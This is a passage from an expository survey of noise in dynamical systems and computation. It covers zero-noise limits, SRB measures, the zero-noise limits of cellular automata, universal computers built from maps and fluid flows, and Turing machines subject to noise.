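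Without noise, a ball dropped at random between −1 and 1 rolls into either valley with equal probability. The zero-noise limit therefore differs from the behavior without noise. *Associative Memory and Generative Diffusion in the Zero-noise Limit* (2025) makes this point for landscapes with many valleys. Each valley's weight in the limit need not match the share of starting points that roll into it, and some valleys may get no weight at all.

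If the noise has a maximum size and the errors are too small to carry the ball over the hilltop, the ball stays on its starting side forever. Each valley has its own long-run distribution at every low noise level, so any split of probability between the two valley floors is a zero-noise limit.

### Sinai-Ruelle-Bowen measures

In a chaotic system, noise can have a much more uniform effect. One example is a rule on the unit square that doubles x and keeps the fractional part. It also divides y by 3, then adds 2/3 if x was at least 1/2. One step stretches the square horizontally, flattens it, cuts it in half and stacks the halves with a gap between them. After n steps, the square becomes 2ⁿ horizontal strips, each 3⁻ⁿ high. After 20 steps, they cover 0.03% of the original area.

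The orbits approach an infinitely fine stack of lines with no area, so no invariant measure has a density over the whole square. But one invariant measure is spread evenly along the lines. It is a Sinai-Ruelle-Bowen (SRB) measure, named after Yakov Sinai, David Ruelle and Rufus Bowen, who introduced such measures in the 1970s. An invariant measure is SRB if nearby orbits separate exponentially in at least one direction and the measure has a density along the expanding directions.

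Suppose that each step also adds a random displacement of at most ε, and that x wraps around at the edges. The displacement has a probability density, and its distribution is the same at every point. The doubling keeps x evenly spread. Each vertical error shrinks by a factor of 3 at every later step, so the total vertical error is at most ε(1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …) = 1.5ε. The noisy long-run distribution is therefore the SRB measure with each piece of probability moved by at most 1.5ε, and it converges to the SRB measure as ε shrinks to zero, for any displacement distribution that meets these conditions.

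This rule tears the square, but smooth uniformly hyperbolic attractors behave in a similar way. For a smooth, invertible rule with an Axiom A attractor that does not split into smaller attractors, Young lists four equivalent descriptions of the same measure:

- It has a density along the expanding directions.
- Its entropy, which is the rate at which an orbit reveals new information, equals its average rate of expansion.
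- It gives the long-run frequencies for almost every starting point near the attractor.
- It is the zero-noise limit.

Yuri Kifer proved the stability under noise, and Young gave another proof in 1986. Kifer's method does not show how fast the noisy distributions converge, according to *Convergence of invariant densities in the small-noise limit*. Viviane Baladi and Young later studied the rate for expanding maps.

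Stability under noise can also hold in systems that do not shrink volume. Qi, Shen and Yi proved it for a large class of small disturbances to conservative systems, if the system has a physical invariant measure with a positive and fairly regular density.

### Why the limit is often an SRB measure

Cowieson and Young, in *SRB Measures as Zero-noise Limits* (2005), explained when the same result holds beyond Axiom A systems. Their argument uses the equality between entropy and expansion. The doubling map x → 2x mod 1 doubles distances, so it expands by one bit per step. If the starting point is drawn from the evenly spread measure, each step also reveals one new binary digit, so the entropy is one bit. A point mass at 0 has the same expansion but zero entropy, because its orbit never leaves 0. Only the evenly spread measure satisfies the equality.

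Let h_ε be the entropy at noise level ε, calculated as if the observer knew the random errors, and let λ_ε be the total rate of expansion. For noise that spreads each state over a region with a density, and that amounts to applying a randomly chosen smooth, invertible rule at each step, h_ε = λ_ε at every positive noise level. The argument then has three steps:

1. Show that entropy does not drop suddenly in the limit, so h₀ is at least the limit of h_ε.
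2. Show that expansion does not jump up in the limit, so λ₀ is at most the limit of λ_ε.
3. Combine these with Ruelle's inequality, h₀ ≤ λ₀, which holds for every smooth system. The result is h₀ = λ₀.

If λ₀ is positive, the zero-noise limit is then an SRB measure or has one as a component. Cowieson and Young proved that the first step works for all infinitely differentiable rules if the randomly chosen rules are uniformly smooth. The second step needs further conditions, such as a consistent separation between expanding and contracting directions.

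The figure-eight attractor shows how the second step can fail. Its centre is a point that attracts orbits in one direction and repels them in another. Both outgoing paths loop round and return to the point, forming an 8. Orbits near the 8 spend longer near the centre on each successive circuit, so the fraction of time they spend there approaches 100%. The only invariant measure on the attractor is a point mass at the centre, and it is both the physical measure and the zero-noise limit. It is not an SRB measure, because it has positive expansion but zero entropy.

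A single fixed point can also determine the zero-noise limit of a chaotic system. Cowieson and Young considered a map of a doughnut-shaped surface that contracts in one direction everywhere. It expands in another direction everywhere except at one fixed point, where distances in that direction stay the same. Orbits leave this point so slowly that the zero-noise limit is concentrated entirely there. *Stochastic stability at the boundary of expanding maps* studies a one-dimensional map with a similar fixed point. When orbits leave quickly enough for an SRB measure to exist, every zero-noise limit is a mixture of that measure and a point mass at the fixed point. The paper also describes a disturbance under which the map is not stochastically stable.

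### The order of the two limits

In a zero-noise limit, time goes to infinity first, and then the noise goes to zero. Taking the limits in the opposite order gives the long-run behavior of the noiseless system, which can be different.

For example, take the chain from the opening section and multiply both switching probabilities by ε, so that it moves from A to B with probability 0.1ε and back with probability 0.2ε. If it starts in A, the probability that it is in A after t steps is

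2/3 + (1/3)(1 − 0.3ε)^t.

This probability approaches 2/3 as t grows with ε fixed between 0 and 1, and approaches 1 as ε falls with t fixed. At ε = 10⁻⁶, it is still 0.9999 after a thousand steps, but 2/3 to many decimal places after a billion. The zero-noise limit is therefore 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B, although the noiseless chain never moves.

The result depends on how the observation time compares with the noise level. In *On small random perturbations of dynamical systems*, Freidlin and Wentzell therefore studied time intervals that lengthen as the noise weakens. On a hyperbolic attractor, both orders of taking the limits give the same result for almost every starting point, because the SRB measure describes both the noiseless orbits and the limit of the noisy ones.

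Researchers also use the term "zero-noise limit" for the limit of a system's paths over a finite time. Suppose x starts at 0 and changes at the rate 2√|x|, upwards if x is positive and downwards if it is negative. It can stay at 0 forever, or leave at any moment along the curve t² or −t², where t is the time since it left, so the equation does not determine its future. Weak symmetric noise pushes it off 0 almost at once, and in the limit it goes up or down with equal probability. *On the zero-noise limit for SDE's singular at the initial time* (2025) proves that vanishing noise selects a unique random flow for certain volume-preserving velocity fields. This determines which paths the system follows, but not its long-run statistics.

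### Which limits a cellular automaton can have

Cellular automata can have much stranger zero-noise limits. *Characterization of the set of zero-noise limits measures of perturbed cellular automata* (Marsan and Sablik, 2024) studies one-dimensional automata under uniform noise, where faults are independent, as usual, and a faulty cell is equally likely to take any state. It considers distributions that stay the same when shifted along the line.

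The limit is simple for automata in which every pattern has at least one predecessor. At any positive noise level, their only long-run distribution has independent, uniformly random cells, so the limit as noise shrinks to zero is the same. This holds even for reversible automata that are universal computers without noise. With noise, they eventually lose all information about their initial state, like the noisy reversible circuits described earlier.

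In general, the set of zero-noise limits must be connected. If the noisy distribution keeps returning close to two different distributions as the noise falls, it can't jump from one to the other, so it also passes through distributions in between.

The set must also be *Π2-computable*, which limits how hard it can be to compute. A set of distributions is Π2-computable if the question "does the set contain a distribution within r of this one?" has the Π2 form described in the opening section: for every n there is an m such that some checkable condition holds. Here n specifies a noise level and a margin of error, and m specifies a lower noise level at which the automaton's long-run distribution is within r plus that margin of the given distribution. An algorithm can confirm the condition for any single n, but the answer is yes only if it holds for all of the infinitely many n.

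Marsan and Sablik proved that the set of zero-noise limits is Π2-computable if it is *uniformly approached*, meaning that the limits are the same whichever long-run distribution one picks at each noise level. Without this condition, they proved only that the set is Π3-computable, a weaker restriction that adds another layer of "for every". They also proved that, conversely, every closed, connected, Π2-computable set of distributions is the set of zero-noise limits of some automaton under uniform noise.

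### An automaton that computes for longer when noise is weaker

The proof of the converse constructs an automaton that uses the noise as a clock. A special symbol, which only a fault can create, starts a new computation on the cells around it. The computation calculates a sequence of patterns and displays each in turn across a growing stretch of cells. When two computations meet, the younger erases the older.

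The computation displayed at a given cell has usually been running for about 1/√ε steps. Over the last t steps, there are about t²/2 combinations of place and time at which a newer computation could have started and reached the cell. One starts at each with probability proportional to ε, so a newer computation is likely to have reached the cell once t² is comparable to 1/ε. Weaker noise therefore gives each computation more time to run, and the cells display patterns from later in the sequence.

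The automaton starts to display its nth pattern after 2^(2^n) steps, which is 65,536 for the fourth pattern and about 4.3 billion for the fifth. Ignoring a factor for the number of cell states, the fourth pattern needs a noise level of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the fifth about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. The tenth would need about 10⁻⁶¹⁶. No physical device could show these limits, so the theorem concerns what is possible in principle.

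The sequence of patterns need not converge. Suppose the share of 1s changes by 1/n at the nth pattern and reverses direction whenever it reaches 0 or 1. The steps shrink to zero, but their sum is infinite, so the share keeps moving back and forth between 0 and 1. The long-run statistics of this automaton therefore do not converge as ε falls to zero.

### Why the limit can be harder to compute

At a fixed noise level ε, the long-run distribution is computable if it is unique and ε is computable. An algorithm can apply the noisy rule to each candidate distribution on a fine grid and discard the region around any candidate that the rule clearly changes. With a fine enough grid, only a small neighbourhood of the correct distribution remains. For maps of an interval with Gaussian noise, *Efficient computation of stationary measures and the Lyapunov Landscape* (2025) develops practical methods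 for calculating these distributions.

Computing the limit also requires knowing when the noise is low enough for the distribution to stop changing. Suppose Marsan and Sablik's automaton runs a program and displays 0s until the program halts and 1s from then on. At noise level ε, the display mostly shows whether the program halts within about 1/√ε steps. The zero-noise limit is therefore all 1s if the program halts and all 0s otherwise. An algorithm that could compute this limit from the automaton's rule would solve the halting problem.

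Even a single automaton can have a unique limit that no algorithm can compute. Number all programs 1, 2, 3, and so on, and let p be the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over every k for which program k halts. The kth binary digit of p is 1 if program k halts and 0 if it doesn't, so computing p would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. But by running more and more programs for longer and longer, the automaton can produce patterns in which the share of 1s approaches p, so that the share in its zero-noise limit is exactly p.

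Marsan and Sablik had also proved in earlier work that no algorithm can decide whether an automaton has a single zero-noise limit.

The type of fault can matter as much as the number of faults. If an automaton never changes any cell, and each fault writes a 1 with probability α and a 0 otherwise, the long-run share of 1s is α at every noise level. Marsan and Sablik added a layer of such cells to their construction, so that the automaton can measure α and use its digits as input. They proved that an arbitrarily small change in α can make one such automaton produce any closed, connected set of limits, even one that is not Π2-computable. No finite number of digits of α is therefore enough to predict this automaton's behaviour as the noise shrinks to zero.

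An automaton that keeps information under noise may have more than one zero-noise limit. Toom's rule on an infinite grid has one long-run distribution with mostly 0s and another with mostly 1s. As the noise falls to zero, these approach all 0s and all 1s, and every mixture of the two is also a zero-noise limit. Marsan and Sablik leave open which sets of limits can occur in one dimension when there is more than one limit of this kind. They note that the only known one-dimensional example is Gács's automaton.

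## 1985 to 2021: universal computers built inside dynamical systems

The circuits and cellular automata described so far store information in many separate parts. So did the physical computers known when Wolfram proposed in 1985 that irreducibility is common in physics, such as a gas of colliding balls. In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, Moore (1990) showed that a single moving point can also run any program. The infinitely many digits of a point's two coordinates in a square can store a Turing machine's tape.

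### A tape written in two numbers

The tape of a Turing machine with the symbols 0 and 1, where 0 also stands for a blank cell, can be encoded as two numbers in base 4. Each symbol 0 becomes the digit 0, and each symbol 1 becomes the digit 2. The symbols to the left of the head, starting with the nearest, become the digits of a number x between 0 and 1. The symbol under the head and those to its right become the digits of a second number, y.

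Suppose the tape reads 10111, with blanks on both sides, and the head is on the fourth symbol. Then x is 0.202 in base 4, which is 0.53125 in decimals, and y is 0.22 in base 4, or 0.625. If the machine's instruction is to replace this 1 with a 0 and move right, the point (x, y) moves as follows:

- To read the symbol, look at the first digit of y. If it is 0, y is at most 1/6, and if it is 2, y is at least 1/2. Here y is 0.625, so the symbol is 1.
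- To write a 0, subtract 1/2 from y, which leaves 0.125.
- To move right, multiply y by 4, which brings the next symbol to the front, and divide x by 4, which makes room for the symbol the head has just left. That symbol is now 0, so it adds nothing to x. The new point is (0.1328125, 0.5).

The formula for the whole step is (x, y) → (x/4, 4y − 2). A move to the left multiplies x by 4 and divides y by 4. The construction keeps track of the machine's internal state by giving each state its own copy of the square, and each instruction sends the point to the copy for the next state.

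In 2007, Morita and Yamaguchi described a universal machine with 17 states and five symbols. Encoding five symbols requires a larger base, but each linear piece of the map still depends only on the state, the symbol under the head and, for moves to the left, the symbol beside it. A map with at most 17 × 5 × 5 = 425 pieces can therefore run any program.

Moore reached this result through what he called a generalized shift. This rule rewrites a few symbols around a marked position in an endless row, then moves the whole row left or right by a number of places that depends on the same few symbols. Moore turned any Turing machine into a generalized shift by writing the machine's state onto the tape beside the head. He then turned the generalized shift into a piecewise-linear map, which cuts the square into finitely many blocks and stretches, squeezes and moves each one. He gave the details in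 a longer paper in 1991.

### Halting as a question about motion

The machine halts if and only if the point enters the halting state's copy of the square. An algorithm that decided, for every starting point with rational coordinates, whether the point ever reaches this region would solve the halting problem, so the question is undecidable.

Moore's example of a hard case was a machine that searches for counterexamples to Fermat's Last Theorem and halts if it finds one. Determining in 1990 whether the corresponding point would ever reach the halting region would have settled a problem open for 350 years. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem, published in 1995, implies that the point never reaches that region.

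Moore used similar encodings to show that no algorithm can decide whether a given point ever returns to its starting position. It is also undecidable whether a map of this kind is chaotic.

A chaotic system such as the doubling map x → 2x mod 1, by contrast, can be easy to predict from exact data. A point that starts at 1/7 moves to 2/7, then 4/7, then back to 1/7. After a billion steps it will be at 2/7, and it will never exceed 0.6. Moore made the same point about the horseshoe map, a standard example of chaos that also works by shifting digits. To predict it t steps ahead, one needs about t digits of the starting point, but only has to look up one of them. In a universal map, someone who knew every digit of the starting point would still have to run the program.

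Moore's maps can be less sensitive to small errors than ordinary chaotic systems. In one map he simulated, the distance between neighbouring points after t steps grew roughly as 2^√t. After 10,000 steps, the distance has grown by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for a map that doubles errors at every step.

Moore also described a physical version, in which a particle bounces between mirrors. Parabolic mirrors stretch or squeeze the pattern of possible paths, and other mirrors return the particle for the next step. Each block of the map needs only one set of mirrors, so the number of mirrors is finite. Replacing the mirrors with steep potential hills gives a smooth three-dimensional potential in which the path of one particle can carry out any computation.

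### An error of one part in a million

In the base-4 encoding, each symbol is a digit with a quarter of the place value of the one before it. The tenth digit has a place value of 4⁻¹⁰, slightly less than one millionth. If x and y each have an error of one part in a million, only about ten symbols on each side of the head can be recovered. This leaves about 2²⁰ distinguishable tapes, or roughly a million.

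The lost symbols affect the computation as soon as the head reaches them. Each move to the right multiplies the error in y by 4, so after ten moves an error of one millionth has grown to about 1, and the symbol under the head is unrelated to the program.

Better equipment doesn't help much, because every extra symbol needs four times the precision. In a square one metre wide, the seventeenth symbol moves the point by about the width of an atom. For a tape with a thousand symbols on one side, errors would have to be smaller than about 10⁻⁶⁰² metres.

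A different encoding would not help much either. At a resolution of one millionth, the square has only about 10¹² distinguishable positions, enough to store about 40 bits. Von Neumann protected each bit by putting copies on separate wires that failed independently. Here all the copies would be stored in the digits of the same two numbers, so a single displacement can corrupt them all.

Later results on noise exploit this limit on memory. Some smooth systems tolerate errors, but in the examples in *Computational Dynamical Systems* (Cotler and Rezchikov, 2024), the tolerance can shrink towards zero in parts of the region.

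### How simple a universal system can be

Moore's piecewise-linear map jumps at the edges of its blocks. In 1994, Pascal Koiran, Michel Cosnard and Max Garzon showed that a continuous piecewise-linear map of a square can also be universal. They started from universal neural networks, which are piecewise-linear maps in many dimensions. The jumps can be removed because the digit encoding leaves gaps. No tape gives a y between 1/6 and 1/2, so the map can take any values there that join the neighbouring pieces.

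According to Cotler and Rezchikov, Moore found universal maps in one dimension. One is a map of an interval and is Lipschitz, meaning that it never stretches distances by more than a fixed factor. Another is a map of the whole line and is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. But for maps of the line with finitely many straight pieces, nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide if one point ever reaches another. In *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation*, Bournez and Pouly (2018) call this a famous open problem.

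In 1995, Eugene Asarin, Oded Maler and Amir Pnueli studied continuous motion in a space that flat walls divide into finitely many regions. A particle moves in a straight line at constant speed within each region and changes direction when it crosses a wall. They proved that whether the particle reaches a given region is decidable in two dimensions but undecidable in three. A path in the plane cannot cross itself, so it must settle into a simple pattern such as a spiral. In three dimensions, paths can pass over and under one another, so they can shuffle the digits of a tape.

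The table compares these systems with the fluid flows described next. "Smooth" means that derivatives of every order exist.

| Universal system | Dimensions | Smoothness | Bounded domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's map of the square | 2 | piecewise linear with jumps; a smooth version exists | yes |
| Continuous map of the square | 2 | piecewise linear without jumps | yes |
| Map of an interval | 1 | Lipschitz | yes |
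| Map of the whole line | 1 | analytic | no |
| Piecewise-constant velocities | 3 | continuous paths with corners | yes |
| Steady fluid on a three-dimensional sphere | 3 | smooth | yes |
| Steady fluid in ordinary space | 3 | analytic | no |

Storing a longer tape requires finer detail in a bounded system, but an unbounded system can use a larger number instead.

### Fluids that compute

Moore asked in 1991 whether a moving fluid could compute. The mathematician Terence Tao later suggested that a fluid able to compute might be made to build smaller and smaller copies of itself, until the fluid's speed became infinite and the equations broke down.

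Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, constructed a universal flow of an ideal fluid, which is incompressible and has no viscosity. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021. The construction has four steps:

1. Start with a universal Turing machine that is reversible, so that no two configurations lead to the same next one. Its blocks then do not overlap after they have moved.
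2. Fill the gaps between the blocks to make a smooth map of a disc that preserves area and leaves points near the edge where they are.
3. Place the disc across a solid ring and let fluid circulate round the ring. Design the flow so that a particle leaving the disc at one point comes back to it at the point the map prescribes. Each lap is then one step of the program.
4. Extend the flow to a three-dimensional sphere, a curved space with finite volume and no edge. Then choose a way of measuring distances that makes the flow a solution of the Euler equations, which govern ideal fluids. A theorem by John Etnyre and Robert Ghrist guarantees that a suitable choice exists.

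The flow is steady, meaning the velocity at each point never changes. The path of one drifting particle encodes the computation, and the particle enters a certain region if and only if the program halts. *Looking at Euler flows through a contact mirror* (2021) describes further flows in which no algorithm can decide whether a particle's path forms a closed loop.

The fourth step makes this flow very different from water in a tank, because distances inside the ring must be distorted to fit the flow. Distances outside the ring are normal. *Towards a Fluid computer* (Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2024) lists as an open problem whether any steady ideal flow on a sphere with its usual distances is universal.

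The same three mathematicians had found a universal steady flow in ordinary space, but it fills all of space and has infinite energy. Each program has its own strip in a plane, and a particle moves along the strip so that its sideways position at distance k encodes the machine's configuration after k steps. These positions are numbers of the form 1/(2^q·3^r·5^s), where q is the machine's state and r and s record the two sides of the tape. If r is only 100, the particle has to pass through an interval narrower than 10⁻⁹⁵. The flow therefore tolerates disturbances only if they fade rapidly with distance. It also computes in a weaker sense, because defining the flow requires tracing the steps of every program to draw its path. On the three-dimensional sphere, by contrast, the particle meets the same fixed flow on every lap.

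In both cases the velocities stay constant and only the particle's position encodes the computation. In *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021), the velocities change over time and the whole flow encodes the computation. The space is bounded, but it may have as many as 10³⁵ dimensions.

Viscosity slows real fluids. Cardona and colleagues calculated what happens if their flow on the sphere starts at M times its original speed in a fluid of viscosity ν. The speed decays as e^(−νt), so a particle never travels farther than the original flow would carry it in a time of M/ν. If each lap of the original flow takes one time unit and performs one step of the program, then with M = 1 and ν = 0.01 the particle completes fewer than 100 steps. Doubling the starting speed doubles this limit but takes four times the energy.

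However, viscosity does not always stop a computation. *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025) constructs universal steady flows that satisfy the Navier-Stokes equations, which include viscosity, on certain curved three-dimensional spaces. The flows are harmonic, which makes the viscous term zero, so viscosity does not slow them down. The result does not show that they would keep computing under noise, because viscosity is a fixed part of the equations and not a source of random errors.

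### The objection about exact real numbers

All these systems depend on positions that are exact real numbers. A critic can object that the undecidability comes from this idealisation, since no instrument could set or read the hundredth digit of a particle's position, and a fluid is made of molecules, so its velocity has no meaning at very small scales.

Exact numbers can produce spurious computers. Suppose the nth binary digit of a number is 1 if a given program has halted by step n and 0 otherwise. Under the doubling map, this number reaches the upper half of the interval if and only if the program halts, but only because its digits already contain the answer. A method for finding the number from the program would solve the halting problem. *The simple dynamics of super Turing theories* (Siegelmann, 1996) describes a related map that is more powerful than any Turing machine.

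In Moore's construction and in the fluid flows, an algorithm must compute the starting point from the program, which rules out this trick. In the base-4 example, a finite input gives two numbers with finitely many non-zero digits, such as 0.53125 and 0.625, that encode only the input. The requirement answers only part of the objection, because every later step must still be exact and the number of digits grows with the tape.

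The theorems concern what the equations permit rather than what nature does. Physicists write the equations of particles and fluids in exact real numbers, and the theorems show that no algorithm can answer every long-run question about the solutions. A general method of prediction therefore has to assume something more, such as noise or a typical starting point. The theorems give little support to Wolfram's broader claim that irreducibility is common in nature, because they concern carefully designed systems. Moore called his own examples "somewhat contrived", although he thought that three bodies moving under gravity might plausibly be as complex. In 2024, Cardona and colleagues still listed as an open problem whether a system of such bodies, however many, can act as a universal computer.

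## 2001 to 2021: Turing machines under noise

Engineers who check the safety of control systems have their own version of the objection about exact real numbers. They study hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a room whose thermostat turns a heater on and off. Even simple hybrid systems can simulate any Turing machine, so no algorithm can always tell whether such a system will reach an unsafe state. After the first proofs of this, researchers began to conjecture that the undecidability comes from extreme sensitivity to errors and never occurs in real systems.

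Whether this is true of Turing machines depends on where the errors occur. They may alter distant parts of the tape, every cell of the tape, or only the actions of the head.

### Worst-case errors of every size

In *Dynamical Properties of Timed Automata* (2000), Anuj Puri studied finite-state machines with clocks. He showed that the usual method of finding their reachable states gives wrong answers if the clocks drift even slightly. He therefore counted a state as reachable if the machine can reach it for every positive drift, however small, and gave an algorithm that finds all such states. Martin Fränzle's *Analysis of hybrid systems* (1999) described a method for proving that hybrid systems are safe. The method can fail only when a system's safety depends on a complete absence of noise.

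The rules x → x and x → x/2 illustrate such dependence. Under either rule, a state that starts at 0 stays there if there are no errors. Now suppose each step can add an error of at most ε. Under x → x, errors can accumulate and carry the state to 1 in about 1/ε steps, however small ε is. Under x → x/2, each step halves the earlier errors, so the state never exceeds 2ε and cannot reach 1 if ε is below 0.5.

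In *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, Asarin and Bouajjani (2001) applied Puri's definition to several kinds of systems, including piecewise-linear maps like Moore's. They gave an algorithm that confirms when a target is unreachable under small enough errors. It divides the space into small cubes and draws an arrow from cube A to cube B if the rule takes some point of A into or close to B. If no path of arrows leads from the starting point's cube to the target's cube, small enough errors cannot carry the system to the target. If there is a path, the algorithm tries again with smaller cubes. It never stops if the target is reachable under errors of every size.

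For exact reachability, by contrast, a finite run can confirm that the system reaches the target, but not that it never will. Asarin and Bouajjani call a system robust if it can reach exactly the same targets without errors as it can under errors of every positive size. For a robust system, one of the two searches always succeeds, so running them side by side decides whether the target is reachable. For the rule x → x and the target 1, both searches go on forever.

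In *Robust computations with dynamical systems*, Bournez, Graça and Hainry extended the theorem to every computable rule that acts on a bounded region and stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. The restriction to bounded regions matters because, in unbounded space, a smooth system can store a Turing machine's tape as whole numbers and simulate the machine despite errors of a fixed size.

Blanc and Bournez (2023), in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*, gave a new proof, partly because they could not fully follow a step in the 2001 proof for piecewise-linear maps. They also proved that a system is robust exactly when, for every unreachable target, there is a region that contains the starting point but not the target, and that the system cannot leave if errors stay below some positive size. For the halving rule, the interval from −2ε to 2ε is such a region.

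### The same errors on a tape

In the base-4 encoding of the previous section, a small displacement of the point changes only the later digits, which hold symbols far from the head. Asarin and Bouajjani used this to define small errors for a Turing machine. Before every step, noise may arbitrarily change any symbols more than n cells from the head, but it does not affect the nearer symbols or the control unit. A larger n means weaker noise. The machine accepts an input at level n if some sequence of permitted changes leads it to an accepting state.

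For any fixed n, this question is decidable, because the only reliable information is the internal state and the 2n + 1 symbols around the head. With ten states, two symbols and n = 10, there are about 21 million combinations. An algorithm can list them, allow any symbol to enter at the edges as the head moves, and check whether an accepting combination is reachable. If there is a level n at which the machine does not accept an input, checking n = 1, 2, 3 and so on eventually finds it.

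A machine that always halts is robust in this sense. It visits only finitely many cells on any input, so errors beyond those cells cannot affect it.

However, the noise does not make the question decidable for every machine. Any program can be rewritten so that it moves ever farther along the tape if it never halts. We can then add a new symbol, #, which the program never writes, and make the machine accept whenever it reads # and reject if the original program halts.

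Without noise, this machine never accepts. With noise at level n, errors can place a # more than n cells away. If the program runs forever, the head eventually reaches the # and the machine accepts, whatever n is. If the program halts, it uses only finitely many cells, and when n is larger than that number, the head never reaches a #. The machine therefore accepts at every noise level exactly when the program never halts. An algorithm that decided whether the machine accepts at every level would solve the halting problem.

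The conjecture about real systems therefore holds for robust systems, but adding small worst-case errors to an arbitrary system only changes which answers an algorithm can confirm. The definition of the errors also matters. Henzinger and Raskin had proved that reachability stays undecidable for hybrid systems under a slightly different definition, which allows small disturbances of the whole trajectory.

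### Random changes everywhere on the tape

In *Noisy Turing Machines*, Asarin and Collins (2005) replaced worst-case errors with random ones. Their machines can have several tapes. The control unit never fails, but before every step, each symbol on every tape changes with probability ε into a randomly chosen different symbol.

Sufficiently weak noise rarely affects a program that halts. In τ steps the head visits at most τ cells of a tape, so the chance that noise changes one of them in that time is at most τ²ε. For a program that halts after 1,000 steps on one tape, with ε = 10⁻⁹, the chance is at most 0.1%.

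At any fixed ε, almost every run that could halt eventually does. Some internal states can never lead to halting, whatever symbols the head reads, and an algorithm can find them by inspecting the machine's rules. Asarin and Collins remove these states and make the machine halt and reject whenever it would have entered one, which doesn't change its probability of accepting. From every remaining state, some sequence of symbols leads to a halt, and noise may put those symbols under the head. For a machine with one tape, ten states and two symbols, at ε = 0.001, the chance of this is at least 10⁻³⁰ in any ten steps. The modified machine therefore halts with probability 1, although the bound allows an average wait of up to 10³¹ steps.

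The probability of accepting is also computable. An algorithm can calculate the probabilities that the machine has accepted, rejected or not yet halted after t steps, because the head can reach only finitely many cells in that time. As t grows, the probability of not having halted falls to zero. Once that probability is below δ, the probability of having accepted within t steps is within δ of the probability of ever accepting.

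### Weak noise as a clock

Asarin and Collins then asked what happens to this probability as ε falls towards zero. They found that a machine can use the noise to time its own computation. To do this, it moves a head right along a blank tape until the head finds a symbol, which can only have been produced by the noise.

When the head reaches the kth cell, noise has acted on that cell for about k steps. In t steps, the head therefore reads about εt²/2 changed cells on average, and it usually stops after about 1/√ε steps. This is about a thousand steps for ε = 10⁻⁶ and a million for ε = 10⁻¹². The automaton of Marsan and Sablik described earlier computes for about the same time.

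A timer that ran until noise changed one particular cell would last about 1/ε steps, but in that time noise would also randomise the rest of the tape.

Even 1/√ε steps are too many for an unprotected computation. At ε = 10⁻⁶, a computation that uses 1,000 cells for 1,000 steps averages about one error. Asarin and Collins therefore run the program on three identical tapes and correct any disagreement by majority vote. This fails only if noise changes two copies of the same symbol. Even without corrections during the run, the chance of this is about 3 × (0.001)² for each symbol, or 0.3% for all 1,000. For a million cells and a million steps at ε = 10⁻¹², it is about 0.0003%, while a single tape would still average about one error.

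To test whether a program halts, the machine runs it on the three protected tapes and the timer on a fourth. It accepts if the program halts before the timer stops, and rejects otherwise. If the program halts after 10,000 steps and ε = 10⁻⁶, the timer almost always stops first and the machine wrongly rejects. At ε = 10⁻¹², the timer stops first only about once in 20,000 runs. As ε falls to zero, the probability of accepting approaches 1 if the program halts and 0 if it never does.

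The same method works for every question in Δ2, the class from the opening section that includes the halting problem. An ordinary algorithm can answer these questions by making repeated guesses that change only finitely often and settle on the correct answer. The machine keeps its latest guess in the control unit, where noise cannot alter it, and outputs that guess when the timer stops. For small enough ε, the timer usually stops after the guess has changed for the last time.

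Only questions in Δ2 can be answered this way. An ordinary computer can estimate the probability of accepting at ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and guess "yes" whenever the estimate is above one half. If the probabilities converge to 0 or 1, these guesses change only finitely often.

The probabilities need not converge. Suppose the control unit holds a bit that switches after 10⁴, 10⁸, 10¹⁶ and 10³² steps, and so on, and the machine accepts if the bit is 1 when the timer stops. At ε = 10⁻¹² the timer usually stops after about a million steps, between the switches at 10⁴ and 10⁸. At ε = 10⁻²⁴ it usually stops after about 10¹² steps, when the bit has the opposite value. The probability of accepting therefore keeps alternating between values near 0 and values near 1 as the noise weakens. Asarin and Collins proved that if a yes-answer only requires the probability to keep returning close to 1,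 the machines can answer exactly the Π2 questions, such as whether a program halts on every input.

### Why this gives no halting test

Using the machine as a halting test requires knowing how small ε must be. This depends on how long the program runs before it halts, and no algorithm can calculate an upper limit on the running time for every program that halts. At any particular noise level, a rejection shows little more than that the program probably did not halt within about 1/√ε steps.

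Reducing the noise a hundredfold lets the machine run the program for about ten times as long, but an ordinary computer can get the same information by running the program for ten times as many steps. At a fixed noise level ε, the noisy machine's probability of accepting is computable, so the machine can do nothing that an ordinary computer cannot. Only the limit as ε goes to zero solves the halting problem, and no experiment at a positive noise level can observe that limit.

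### Faults at the head only

Ilir Çapuni and Peter Gács studied machines with an unreliable processor and reliable memory. At each step, a fault can change the symbol the head writes, the next internal state and the direction of movement. Cells away from the head keep their symbols.

The head can damage only one cell at a time, but a run of faults can rewrite a stretch of tape and leave the head in the middle of it. The rewritten stretch may look like part of a normal computation, so the machine may continue with the wrong computation.

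Çapuni and Gács, in *A Turing Machine Resisting Isolated Bursts Of Faults*, first presented in 2012, constructed a machine that survives bursts of up to β faults if the bursts are far enough apart. It stores each symbol of the original machine in a block of cells, computes every new symbol three times, and takes a vote before replacing the old one. The head also repeatedly goes back to check nearby cells. If β = 10, it moves 180 cells forward, 220 back and 220 forward, so it takes 620 steps to advance 180 cells. The machine is slower than the original by only a constant factor.

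Independent faults occasionally produce much longer bursts. Çapuni and Gács (2021), in *A reliable Turing machine*, handled these with a hierarchy of simulated machines, like the one in Gács's one-dimensional automaton. Their theorem applies when the fault probability ε is below a fixed positive threshold. Suppose that a noiseless machine receives an input of length n and writes a one-symbol answer at step t. The reliable machine has these properties:

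- It starts with the input encoded in blocks of at most a constant times (log n)^α₁ cells.
- At any time after t·(log t)^(α₂ log log t) steps, its output cell shows the correct answer with probability at least 1 − cε.

The constants α₁, α₂ and c do not depend on n or t. The input must be encoded because a fault could otherwise destroy part of it when the head first reads it. The code depends only on the input's length, so the input can be encoded without knowing how long the computation will take. The machine moves the computation to higher levels of the hierarchy as it continues, and these levels have stronger protection.

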